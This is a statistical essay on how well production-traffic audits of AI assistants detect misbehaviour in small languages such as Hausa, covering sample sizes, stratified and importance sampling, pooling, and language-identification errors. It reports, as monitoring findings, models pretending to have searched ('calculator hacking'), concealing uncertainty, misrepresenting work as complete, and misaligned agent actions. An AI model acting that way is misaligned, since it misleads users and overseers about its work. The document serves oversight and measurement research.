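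The forecasts were fairly accurate, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a real rate of 10 cases per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. OpenAI's older method uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and it covers only some of the categories. In those categories, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, and the older method did so in 7.

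For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product.

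All these rates combine every language in the sample, and the study reports no rates for individual languages. A combined rate can hide a serious problem in a small language. Suppose a kind of misbehaviour occurs in 50 of every 100,000 conversations in most languages, but ten times as often in one language with 0.1% of the traffic. That language raises the combined rate from 50 to only 50.45 per 100,000. In a sample of 700,000 conversations, this adds about three cases to an expected 350, while chance alone commonly moves the total by 19 in either direction.

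The wrong dose of fever syrup in the Kano example might not count as misbehaviour even if the sample included it. The category for fabricated facts covers only claims that the model's own reasoning indicates are untrue. The search for new kinds of misbehaviour targets misalignment, such as deceiving the user, rather than honest mistakes about a dose. OpenAI writes that the method could measure any property of a model in use, so the company could add a grader for wrong doses. The calculations below assume that somebody is looking for the failure.

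### The ten-case rule

The detection threshold is the lowest failure rate that an audit of a given size would find with a stated probability. Williams and colleagues calculated one for new kinds of misbehaviour, which no grader is counting yet. They assumed that there were at most ten new kinds and that the audit would find any that appeared at least ten times in the sample. They accepted a 5% chance of missing at least one kind, or 0.5% for each.

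The threshold is then the smallest rate θ that satisfies:

$$\Pr[\text{Binomial}(N, \theta) < 10] \le \frac{0.05}{10}$$

*N* is the number of conversations in the sample, and Binomial(*N*, θ) is the number of failures if each conversation independently has a chance θ of containing one. The left side is therefore the chance that the sample contains fewer than ten failures.

To satisfy the rule, the average number of failures has to be about 20, which leaves a 0.5% chance of getting fewer than ten. If the average were ten, the actual number would fall below ten almost half the time. With 700,000 conversations, the threshold is therefore 20 divided by 700,000, or one conversation in 35,000 (0.00286%).

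The result depends much more on the ten-case assumption than on the assumed number of new kinds. Assuming 100 new kinds instead of ten raises the required average only from 20 cases to about 24, whereas an average of 5.3 cases would be enough if the audit could recognise a new failure from a single case. There is little evidence that ten cases suffice. When the researchers ran the audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, which was new in that model, but this is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one.

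The 0.00286% threshold applies to the post-release check on GPT-5.4, which used the sample of 700,000 conversations. The forecast from GPT-5.2's traffic used about 200,000 conversations, so by the same rule its threshold would be 0.01%, or one conversation in 10,000.

OpenAI gives a lower floor in its post, warning that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages (0.0005%). This is about a sixth of the threshold for 700,000 conversations. OpenAI gives no derivation for the figure, but a behaviour at this rate would appear once on average in a sample of 200,000. In a sample of 700,000, it would appear 3.5 times on average, with a 97% chance of appearing at least once but only about a 0.3% chance of appearing ten or more times. The two figures are compatible if OpenAI's floor is roughly the rate at which known behaviours start to be missing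 from the sample, since the higher threshold is for finding an unknown behaviour almost every time.

### Thresholds for a single language

If a failure occurs in only one language, the audit can find it only in that language's conversations. The table applies the ten-case rule to languages of different sizes, assuming that each language's share of the sample equals its share of the traffic.

| Share of traffic | Conversations in a sample of 700,000 | Detection threshold | Conversations in a sample of 200,000 | Detection threshold |
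|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 700,000 | 0.00286% | 200,000 | 0.01% |
| 1% | 7,000 | 0.29% | 2,000 | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 700 | 2.8% | 200 | 9.7% |
| 0.01% | 70 | 26% | 20 | 74% |
| 0.001% | 7 | none | 2 | none |

The last row has no threshold because the rule requires ten failures and the sample has only seven conversations in that language. In a sample of 700,000 conversations, the audit cannot reach ten failures in any language that makes up less than one in 70,000, even if the model fails every time.

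At the invented share used earlier, one conversation in 10,000, Hausa would be in the fourth row. The model would have to fail in about a quarter of Hausa conversations for the larger sample to be almost sure to contain ten cases, and in about three quarters for the smaller sample.

Less extreme failures can affect many people without coming near the threshold. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one of every 200 conversations in a language with 0.1% of the traffic. The sample of 700,000 would contain 700 conversations in that language and an average of 3.5 failures. The chance of ten or more is about 0.3%, so an audit that needs ten cases would almost certainly miss the problem. Across all languages, the failure occurs once in 200,000 conversations, which is the floor in OpenAI's post. An assistant with 100 million conversations a week would still give this dangerous advice in 500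 of them.

A good auditor might notice the problem from three or four cases, especially if they were all in the same language. But even an auditor who could recognise it from a single case would miss failures too rare to appear in the sample. For a 99.5% chance that the sample includes at least one failure, the failure rate would have to be 0.75% with 700 conversations and 7.3% with 70. The threshold rises if the audit fails to recognise some of the failures it samples. If it recognised only 40% of failures in the language, the ten-case threshold for 700 conversations would rise from 2.8% to 7.1%.

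Taking a larger uniform sample is an inefficient way to fix this. To find a failure that occurs in one of 200 conversations, an audit needs about 4,000 conversations in the affected language under the ten-case rule. If that language has 0.1% of the traffic, a uniform sample would need 4 million conversations to include 4,000 in that language, and the rest would be in other languages. Sampling more heavily from small languages would require far fewer conversations.

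### Known failures that are more common in one language

It is much easier to detect that a known failure is unusually common in a language, because the developer already has a grader for it and a normal rate for comparison. Take a baseline of 50 cases per 100,000 conversations, or 0.05%. This is close to OpenAI's estimates for harassment, which were 0.047% of replies in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and 0.056% in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model.)

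Suppose harassment in the language with 700 conversations is ten times as common as the baseline, so the rate is again one in 200. At the baseline rate, 700 conversations would contain 0.35 cases on average, and two or more would turn up by chance slightly less than 5% of the time, so an analyst can treat two cases as a warning. At the tenfold rate, the sample would contain 3.5 cases on average, and the analyst would find at least two 86% of the time.

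So a sample with 3.5 expected cases will rarely reveal a new failure under the ten-case rule, but it is usually enough to show that a known failure is too common. The 86% is the test's power, the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. The next table shows how many conversations in a language a developer needs for 80% power, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rate is normal.

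| Real rate compared with a baseline of 0.05% | Conversations needed | Share of a 700,000 sample |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times | about 600 | 0.09% |
| Five times | about 2,200 | 0.3% |
| Twice | about 18,000 | 2.6% |

These calculations are exact and treat the baseline rate as known. Because cases come in whole numbers, power can fall as the sample grows. Above about 710 conversations, two cases are no longer unusual enough, and the test requires three. Power to detect a tenfold rate then drops below 80% until the sample reaches about 860. For detecting a doubling, a common approximation based on the bell curve gives 16,000 conversations, which is slightly too few.

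If ChatGPT's traffic had the same mix of languages as the public WildChat collection, a sample of 700,000 would be large enough to detect a doubling in the rate of harassment in Chinese, Russian and French. Spanish, at 2.66% of WildChat, would be borderline. German, at 1.30%, would fall short, so a developer could miss a doubling in a language with tens of millions of speakers.

An analyst who checks many languages also faces false alarms. Zhao and colleagues counted 68 languages in WildChat, and testing for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in each would take 1,360 comparisons. With a 5% false-alarm rate for each comparison, up to 68 comparisons would look suspicious on average even if the model behaved equally well in every language. The analyst could require stronger evidence by dividing the 5% among all 1,360 comparisons. In the language with 700 conversations, the warning level would then rise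 from two cases to five, and the chance of detecting misbehaviour at ten times the usual rate would fall from 86% to 27%.

OpenAI accepts more false alarms when it compares whole models. For the GPT-5.6 system card, it used Fisher's exact test, which calculates how easily chance could produce the difference between two counts. OpenAI allowed a 10% chance of a false alarm in each comparison and did not correct for testing many categories. The changes that passed this test included a 10% fall in how often the model concealed uncertainty and a fall of about 30% in how often it misrepresented its work as complete.

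Changes this small would be hard to find in a single language. GPT-5.4 concealed uncertainty in 247 of every 100,000 replies. An analyst would need roughly 480,000 conversations from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall from that rate. A sample of 700,000 conversations would include 7,000 in a language with 1% of the traffic.

### When an audit finds no failures

A small sample with no failures in it may look reassuring, but it leaves room for a high failure rate. If failures occur at rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent conversations is:

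$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

A sample of size *n* has about a 5% chance of containing no failures when the true failure rate *p* is about 3/*n*. An auditor who finds no failures can therefore be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI simulated the model's behaviour on 54,218 coding tasks and found no actions at its highest severity level, which it reserves for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the rate on similar tasks could still be as high as one in 18,000, assuming that the tasks were independent and the monitor would have recognised such an action.

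With 700 clean conversations in a language, the upper limit is 0.43%, so the failure could still be more than eight times as common as the 0.05% baseline used above for other languages. With 70 clean conversations the limit is about 4%, and with 20 it is about 14%. The last two figures come from the exact formula, because 3/*n* is slightly too high for small samples.

### Many conversations from a few users

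So far, each conversation has counted as a separate piece of evidence. Williams and colleagues make the same assumption when they calculate their threshold, and they do not report how many people produced the conversations. In a small language, a few enthusiasts could account for much of the traffic.

A random sample of a language's traffic is unbiased for the period it covers, even if only a few people wrote that traffic. The GPT-5.4 sample, which came from two weeks in March 2026, should therefore represent a language's traffic in those weeks. But a developer also wants to know how the model will treat other speakers and next month's users, and ten conversations with one person provide less evidence of that than one conversation with each of ten people.

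Suppose an audit samples 700 conversations, and a failure affects one user in 50 every time they use the assistant, perhaps because they write in a particular dialect. If 700 people supply one conversation each, the sample will include 14 affected users on average and almost certainly at least one. If 70 people supply ten each, there is a 24% chance that none of them is affected. If ten people supply 70 each, that chance is 82%.

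Most failures depend only partly on who the user is. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size, the number of independent conversations that would give the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here *n* is the number of conversations and *m* is the number from each user. The correlation ρ measures how much more alike one person's conversations are than conversations from different people. It is 0 if the user makes no difference and 1 if each user's conversations either all fail or all succeed. With 70 users, ten conversations each and a correlation of 0.3, the 700 conversations give about as much information as 189 independent ones.

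Very active users can reduce the number much further. If one person supplies 350 of the 700 conversations and another 350 people supply one each, *m* becomes an average over conversations:

$$m = \frac{350 \times 350 + 350 \times 1}{700} = 175.5$$

Even with a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is then about 38. If the auditor found no failures, the rule of three would give an upper limit on the failure rate of about 8% instead of 0.43%. Most of this loss comes from giving the very active user half the weight in the estimate. Keeping one conversation per person would leave the auditor with 351 independent conversations, which is half as many but a much better sample.

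OpenAI's sampling could add to the imbalance because it selects messages at random, rather than people or conversations. A conversation with 40 user messages is 20 times as likely to enter the sample as one with two, so a language in which people typically have short conversations will make up a smaller share of the sample than of all conversations.

Results can also change with the period a sample covers. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under the same model than from one model to the next, although changes to the product during those weeks may explain some of the variation. Two weeks of traffic in a small language might reflect a school exam, an election or one person's project.

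### Conversations that never enter the sample

A uniform sample represents only the traffic it is drawn from. For their ChatGPT analysis, Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, employee conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding product Codex and the API, through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own services. They also left out conversations with file attachments, for technical reasons, and considered only the "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. They note that their rates best represent this filtered traffic.

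These exclusions could remove a large part of what a small community does with the models. If a health charity built a Hausa advice line on the API, the sample would include none of its conversations. It would also omit a conversation in which a parent attached a file of medicine instructions. OpenAI has good reasons for some of these exclusions, such as respecting users' choices about their data, but the audit provides no evidence about the conversations it leaves out.

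One possible effect is that a language's share of the sample shrinks. Suppose a language has 0.1% of all traffic, and the exclusions remove 60% of its conversations but only 20% of conversations overall. Its share of the remaining traffic is then:

$$0.1\% \times \frac{0.4}{0.8} = 0.05\%$$

A sample of 700,000 would contain 350 of its conversations instead of 700, and the ten-case threshold would rise from 2.8% to 5.6%. But if business customers write mostly in English, leaving them out gives smaller languages a larger share. Outsiders cannot tell which happens without a breakdown of the included and excluded traffic by language.

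The other possible effect is that the failure rate differs between included and excluded conversations. If *x* is the excluded share of a language's traffic, the overall failure rate is:

$$p = (1-x)\,p_{\text{included}} + x\,p_{\text{excluded}}$$

Suppose the model fails in 0.2% of the included conversations and 2% of the excluded ones, perhaps because the excluded services receive more medical questions. If 60% of the traffic is excluded, the overall failure rate is 1.28%, more than six times what the audit would measure. A larger sample reduces the error that comes from having too few conversations, but it would not reduce this one, because OpenAI would still measure 0.2% even if it graded every included conversation.

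Some simulations use only a company's internal traffic. The 54,218 tasks in the GPT-6 Astra simulation came from OpenAI employees using Codex. On those tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misaligned actions, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that such results are mainly evidence of risks within the company, because outside users do different things with the models. The results are useful evidence about coding agents, but employees' programming tasks are weak evidence of how the model answers a medical question in Hausa.

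Past conversations also leave out people who have not started using the assistant. If a new model is much better at Hausa, more people may use it in Hausa, and they may ask about different things from the early users. Suppose Hausa's share of conversations rises from 0.01% to 0.1% after release. A simulation based on 200,000 earlier conversations would have had only 20 in Hausa from which to predict how the model would treat the newcomers. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that past traffic may not match how people use a more capable model, and they suggest sampling from the most recent conversations. That would help with gradual changes, but the newcomers' conversations would become available only after release.

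## Sampling and estimation methods for small groups

A developer can use stratified sampling to include enough conversations in a small language. This means deciding in advance how many conversations to draw from each language, then weighting the results by each language's real share of traffic.

Williams and colleagues sampled ChatGPT traffic uniformly, but they suggest stratified sampling as a future improvement, to oversample conversations in which misbehaviour is likely. A developer could use the same method to oversample conversations in small languages.

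### Fixed quotas for small languages

In a stratified sample, the estimate of the overall failure rate is a weighted average of the rates in each language:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_h W_h\,\hat{p}_h \qquad\qquad \text{Var}(\hat{p}) = \sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}$$

Here $W_h$ is language *h*'s share of real traffic, $n_h$ is the number of conversations sampled in that language, $p_h$ is its true failure rate, and $\hat{p}_h$ is the failure rate in the sample. The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate.

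Suppose 50 small languages each make up 0.1% of the traffic, and the developer can grade 700,000 conversations. A uniform sample would contain about 700 conversations in each small language, which gives a detection threshold of 2.8% under the ten-case rule. The developer instead draws 7,000 from each small language, which uses half the grading capacity, and divides the other 350,000 among the remaining languages in proportion to their traffic. The threshold in each small language falls to about 0.29%. A uniform sample would need 7 million conversations to match that.

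In return, the threshold for failures that occur only in the larger languages doubles, from 0.00286% to 0.0057%, or one conversation in 17,500. The threshold for a failure that is equally common everywhere stays the same, because it could appear in any of the 700,000 conversations. The estimate of the overall rate becomes a little less precise. For a failure that occurs in 50 of every 100,000 conversations, the standard error rises from 2.7 to 3.6 per 100,000.

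When small languages are oversampled, weighting the results by each group's share of traffic is essential to estimating the overall failure rate. If small languages made up 5% of traffic but half the sample, and the model failed in 0.5% of their conversations and 0.05% of the rest, the true overall rate would be 0.0725%. An unweighted average would give 0.275%.

Quotas can't enlarge the sample once the developer is grading every conversation in a language. If people have only 200 conversations a week in that language, collecting 7,000 takes 35 weeks, and the model may change in that time. OpenAI's study covered a period of about that length and included four successive models. Deployment simulation partly solves this problem, because a developer that is allowed to keep old prompts can replay all of them with its newest model, though the prompts may still come from the same few people.

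*Sample-Size Scaling of the African Languages NLI Evaluation* (2026) tested two models in 16 African languages and recommends at least 300 examples per evaluation, because smaller subsets often made the models look better than they were. That advice concerns a test of language understanding, where mistakes are common. For rare failures, 300 is a very small sample, since a system with a 1% failure rate could show no failures in 300 conversations.

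### Cheap screening, then reweighting

Importance sampling draws more cases from where failures are likely, then counts each case in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. Pinterest uses it every day to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. As Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain, existing safety models first give each item a risk score. The chance of drawing an item is proportional to its number of views multiplied by its score plus a small constant, which keeps low-scoring items in the running. A language model labels the sampled items, and the estimate is:

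$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\sum_i C_i Y_i / p_i}{\sum_i C_i / p_i}$$

Here $C_i$ is the item's number of views, $Y_i$ is 1 if it breaks the rules and 0 if not, and $p_i$ is its chance of selection on each draw. The risk score affects only which items the model labels. In three policy areas, samples drawn with this method contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples of the same size drawn by views alone.

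A developer can also rely too heavily on the score. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues found that using the score narrowed the 95% confidence interval by about 46%, but raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with the plain score. The interval widened because a few low-scoring items then carried very large weights.

The method is much less useful in a language that the screen cannot process. The assistant in the earlier example has 10 million English and 10,000 Hausa conversations a week, 1% of which contain a mistake. The developer runs a screen that takes little compute on all of them, then grades every conversation it flags and one in 1,000 of the rest. Each mistake found in that sample of the rest counts as 1,000. The example assumes that the grader is always right.

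If the screen flags 80 of the 100 Hausa mistakes, the developer sees those 80. If it flags none, the sample contains an average of 0.1 Hausa mistakes a week, as it did without a screen. In about 90% of weeks, the developer would find none and estimate that there were none. In most other weeks, it would find one and estimate 1,000, ten times the true number. These estimates are correct on average over many weeks, but a single week's estimate is not useful.

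If the developer graded only flagged conversations, the Hausa estimate would be zero every week, and no amount of extra data would correct it. Every conversation therefore needs some chance of selection, and that chance should be fairly high in a language where nobody has tested the screen. If the developer graded one in ten of the unflagged Hausa conversations, about 1,000 a week, it would find about ten mistakes, count each as ten, and typically estimate a total of between 70 and 130.

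It is also hard to notice when a screen fails in one small language. When Dobi and colleagues made their simulated risk score much worse at recognising violations, the estimates stayed accurate on average, but the confidence interval widened by 63%. Pinterest watches for such changes by tracking the number of violations in its samples. A screen that failed only in Hausa would barely change that number, because most of the violations come from other languages.

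### Learning more from each prompt

A developer that can't get more Hausa prompts can still run each one it has many times, which can reveal harmful answers that a single run misses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next token. When it answered each question 10,000 times with normal randomness, 74.0% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer.

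To avoid generating 10,000 answers per question, they altered each model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, took answers from that version, and corrected for the change:

$$\hat{P}(\text{harmful}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here *k* is the number of answers, $p(x_i)$ is the original model's probability of giving answer $x_i$, $q(x_i)$ is the unsafe version's probability, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if a judge model labels the answer harmful and 0 if not.

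Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version gives the same answer once in ten. Among 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 50 will be harmful. Each counts as one thousandth because the original model is 1,000 times less likely to give it, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. 500 answers from the original model would probably include no harmful ones. In the experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling.

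Angell and colleagues blend the unsafe version with the original model so that it has some chance of giving every harmful answer the original could give. In practice, the blend can still produce harmful answers in the wrong proportions. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) collected a billion answers from a small model to see what its rare behaviours looked like, then tested several ways of producing them on demand. No method both took little compute and stayed faithful to the original, and the less faithful methods gave worse estimates of how often the behaviour occurred.

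*PosteriorBench* used only English prompts, so how well these methods work in Hausa is unknown. Angell and colleagues made their models unsafe by steering them along the direction linked to refusals. Harmful Hausa questions barely move small open models along the English version of that direction. A developer would have to check that the steering also works in Hausa and that the judge recognises harmful Hausa answers. The developer would also need the model's weights, which outside auditors of commercial models do not have.

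Results for an English question cannot be used as estimates for its Hausa translation, because translation changes the wording far more than rephrasing in English does. Even when Angell and colleagues rephrased their English questions without trying to trick the models, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully when asked how to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance for the worst of 25 rewordings.

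Repeated answers can also help to forecast failures that have not happened yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start with the probability *p* that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour. They convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), and find that among the riskiest queries the scores follow a simple pattern:

$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b$$

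$\psi_n$ is the score that only one query in *n* exceeds. The method fits a line with coefficients *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in a test set, then uses the line to predict the worst query's score in a much larger set. When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

The forecasting method from Jones and colleagues is attractive for a small language because a few hundred prompts might indicate what to expect from tens of thousands. But it assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, so the prompts have to come from real Hausa users. With only 200 prompts, the ten riskiest might all come from one person.

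### Borrowing from similar languages

Instead of collecting more data, an analyst can combine the few results in one language with results from others. This is called partial pooling. A simple version is:

$$\text{pooled rate} = \frac{x + m\,p_0}{n + m}$$

*x* is the number of failures the audit found in *n* conversations, $p_0$ is the failure rate in comparable languages, and *m* is the weight given to that rate, measured in conversations.

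Suppose an audit finds 3 failures in 200 Hausa conversations, a raw rate of 1.5%. The average in other languages is 0.1%, and the analyst gives that average the same weight as 2,000 conversations. This adds 2 failures and 2,000 conversations to the Hausa data, so the pooled rate is 5 in 2,200, or about 0.23%.

Pooling helps keep analysts from pursuing results that are due to chance. If 50 languages all had a true failure rate of 0.1% and the audit covered 200 conversations in each, about nine languages would have at least one failure, and therefore an observed rate of 0.5% or more. With the same prior, the pooled estimate for a language with one failure in 200 conversations is only 0.14%.

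But if the true rate in Hausa is 1.5%, the pooled estimate is less than a sixth of the true rate, and its 95% interval, about 0.07% to 0.47%, excludes it. The raw count of three failures in 200 conversations was a clear warning, because a language with a true rate of 0.1% would produce three or more only about once in 900 audits. An analyst who looks only at pooled rates could therefore miss the language the audit is meant to find. It is safer to use pooled rates as estimates and raw counts to decide which languages need review, and to have a Hausa speaker read the three failed conversations.

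The outcome also depends heavily on the prior. If the average from other languages were worth only 100 conversations, the Hausa estimate would be 1.03%. If it were still worth 2,000 but came from languages with a 1% failure rate, the estimate would be 1.05%. The more failure rates truly differ between languages, the lower *m* should be. Analysts can measure those differences best in languages with plenty of data, but those languages may resemble one another more than they resemble Hausa.

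Conclusions from one set of languages are also less certain when applied to others. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) examined models' scores in 61 languages and found that the standard errors rose considerably when the choice of languages was treated as random. The item response model that predicted results for a left-out language also relies on information from other languages, so it has the same weakness if the new language is unlike the rest.

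### Small area estimation

Government statisticians have long had this problem with places that have few survey respondents. Their methods, known as small area estimation, usually replace the single average $p_0$ with a prediction for each place. To estimate poverty in each county, the U.S. Census Bureau combines the survey result with a regression prediction:

$$\text{estimate} = (1-B) \times \text{survey result} + B \times \text{prediction} \qquad B = \frac{V_s}{V_s + V_m}$$

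$V_s$ is the sampling variance of the survey result, and $V_m$ measures how far true values tend to lie from the regression's predictions. The prediction gets more weight when the survey result is less certain. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *2010 - 2024 County-Level Estimation Details*, the predictors come from administrative records and census data, and the regression uses survey data even from counties too small for the bureau to publish their survey results. The bureau then scales the county figures to match state totals.

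For languages, the predictors could include the amount of online text, the model's score on a multilingual exam and the failure rate on translated test prompts. Suppose these predict a failure rate of 0.6% in Hausa, and true rates typically lie within half a percentage point of such predictions. If 3 of 200 sampled conversations fail (1.5%), the prediction gets about 75% of the weight and the estimate is 0.83%. If none fail, the estimated sampling variance is zero and the prediction gets no weight, so analysts would need a version of the formula designed for small counts.

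A regression can still give wrong estimates with narrow margins of error for unusual places. Yavuz and Kaplan (2026) studied this in *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* using US school tests, where officials do not publish a group's average if the sample has fewer than 62 students. In a simulation, they compared a standard pooling model with one that lets the effect of each predictor vary between states.

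The standard model's 95% intervals contained the true average 72% of the time when states were similar and 50% of the time when they differed. For Asian students in Alaska, the figure was 2%. The flexible model's intervals contained the true average 93% of the time in both cases.

Among states that differed, the flexible model's average error was smaller for groups of more than 30 students (5.2 points compared with 6.4) but much larger for groups of three or fewer (22.3 compared with 8.5). Yavuz and Kaplan point out that their simulation set the true averages of the smallest groups near the national average, which favoured heavy pooling. For a language with almost no conversations, the accuracy of the estimate depends almost entirely on whether that language is typical, and there is too little data to tell.

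Rankings of languages need particular care because differences in sample size can distort them. *All maps of parameter estimates are misleading* (1999) analyses the same problem in maps of counties. Raw rates tend to put languages with small samples at the top and bottom of the list, because a single failure changes their rates so much. Heavy pooling moves those languages towards the middle, so the languages at the extremes tend to be those with more data.

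### Replaying public conversations

Outside auditors have no production traffic to sample or pool. To test whether public chats could replace it, Williams and colleagues drew 100,000 random conversations from WildChat and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply. They compared the rates of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates in real ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent ChatGPT conversations.

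That is surprisingly good for chats two to three years old, but individual predictions can be much further off. In Sheahan and Carroll's version of the test, which covered five models, 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agentic work, such as lying about tool use.

Neither study gives the error for any single language. English makes up about half of WildChat, so predictions could be good overall even if they were poor for every small language. WildChat's mostly technical users probably also asked about different things than parents in Kano do.

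WildChat's language labels are public, so an auditor interested in one language can select its conversations directly instead of sampling at random. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would include about 100 in a language that makes up 0.1% of the collection, which gives a ten-case threshold of about 19%. The auditor could lower the threshold to about 2% by replaying all of the roughly 1,000 conversations in that language. If the whole collection has only 100 conversations in a language, the threshold stays at 19%. WildChat's labels do not include Hausa, so an auditor studying Hausa would first have to find the conversations with different software.

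Comparing models on the same prompts is less demanding of the data than estimating real failure rates. Sheahan and Carroll compared 15 models from four companies using 10,000 WildChat prompts and the companies' paid interfaces, so outsiders could do the same in a language of their choice. But even with 100,000 conversations, Williams and colleagues correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower real rate only 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. A comparison based on 1,000 conversations could reveal only large differences. OpenAI could show how far to trust such audits by publishing the error in WildChat-based estimates for each language in which it has enough traffic to measure the real rate.

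## Errors in language identification, graders and safety classifiers

An auditor who wants to oversample or replay Hausa conversations has to find them first. Language-identification software compares the words or letter sequences in a text with patterns from the languages it covers, then outputs the most likely language, usually with a score. A grader or safety classifier then evaluates the selected conversations, and errors from both steps affect the measured failure rate.

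### Why a rare language's label attracts other text

An identifier can miss Hausa conversations, or it can label conversations in other languages as Hausa. The second error matters more than its rate suggests, because there is so much other text to mislabel. The share of labelled conversations that are really in the language is:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,x}{r\,x + f\,(1-x)}$$

Here *x* is the language's share of traffic, *r* is the share of its conversations that the identifier finds, and *f* is the share of all other conversations that it mislabels as this language.

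Suppose Hausa makes up 0.01% of conversations, and a language identifier finds all of them but also labels 0.1% of other conversations as Hausa. In a million conversations, it would correctly label 100 as Hausa and mislabel about 1,000. Only about 9% of the conversations labeled Hausa would be in Hausa.

This can hide a serious problem. If the assistant fails in 5% of Hausa conversations and 0.1% of others, the failure rate in conversations labelled Hausa will be about 0.55%. It also makes quotas less effective, because a quota of 7,000 conversations labelled Hausa would contain only about 640 that are actually in Hausa. The ten-case threshold for a failure specific to Hausa would then be about 3.1% instead of 0.29%.

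People who collect web text have this problem on a larger scale. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) describes an identifier that finds 9,900 of the 10,000 documents in a rare language. It also wrongly includes 10 million others, because it has a false positive rate of 0.01% and searches 100 billion documents. Some of the errors come from emoji, badly converted PDFs and chance overlaps between unrelated languages, and chats also contain emoji and pasted documents.

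For 90% of the conversations labelled Hausa to be in Hausa, the identifier could give that label to no more than about one in 90,000 (0.0011%) of the conversations in other languages. The best identifiers come close on average. *What Language is This?* (2026) reports false positive rates of 0.0027% for the widely used fastText method and 0.0020% for a newer one, UniLID. At those rates, 79% of the conversations labelled Hausa would be in Hausa with fastText, and 83% with UniLID.

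Other tests give much higher rates. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven identifiers on 76 languages that all of them cover. GlotLID had the lowest average false positive rate, 0.1%, and the others ranged from 0.2% to 1.4%. These averages depend on the mix of languages in the test, so they don't apply directly to chat traffic. A developer would need to know how often its identifier mistakes English for Hausa, because most of the non-Hausa text is English.

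A stricter setting can reduce false matches, but it also misses some real text. *KréyoLID From Language Identification Towards Language Mining* (2025) searched for French Guianese Creole by requiring a minimum number of distinctive words in each document. The loosest setting found 197 real documents and 1,068 false ones, while a stricter setting found 158 real documents and four false ones. The stricter setting works well for building a text collection but less well for monitoring, because the documents it missed had few distinctive words, and many chat messages are short.

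### Related languages, mixed messages and unusual spelling

Language identifiers make most of their mistakes on particular pairs of languages. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a large multilingual web collection, explains that false positives are often rare for a distinctive language but common when a closely related language has far more text online. Speakers who checked samples for *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) found that over 97% of the labels were correct in most languages they inspected. But about 30% of the texts labeled Asturian were in Spanish or in a different minority language of Spain.

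Language identifiers can also make the opposite error and label a small community's language as English. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used a simple identifier to remove English lines from their data, but had to exempt Nigerian Pidgin, Shona, Southern Sotho, Irish and Scottish Gaelic because it misclassified too many lines in those languages as English. A company using the same software would count many Nigerian Pidgin conversations as English and leave them out of a quota for Nigerian Pidgin.

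Language identifiers are less accurate on web text than tests on clean text suggest. For *CommonLID*, speakers labelled 373,230 lines of web text in 109 languages. The usual measure is F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if the software finds most of a language's text and rarely labels other text as that language. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues found that GlotLID averaged 96.5 on professionally translated sentences but 68.6 on the web lines, counting only languages it covers. The two tests include different languages, which may explain part of the drop. The researchers also used existing identifiers, including GlotLID, to find text to label, so text that all the identifiers miss was unlikely to enter the test.

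Using a large language model to identify languages doesn't solve the problem of misidentification. On African languages, GPT-5 scored 66.6 and GlotLID scored 90.6, though GPT-5 nearly matched GlotLID on the 76 widely covered languages.

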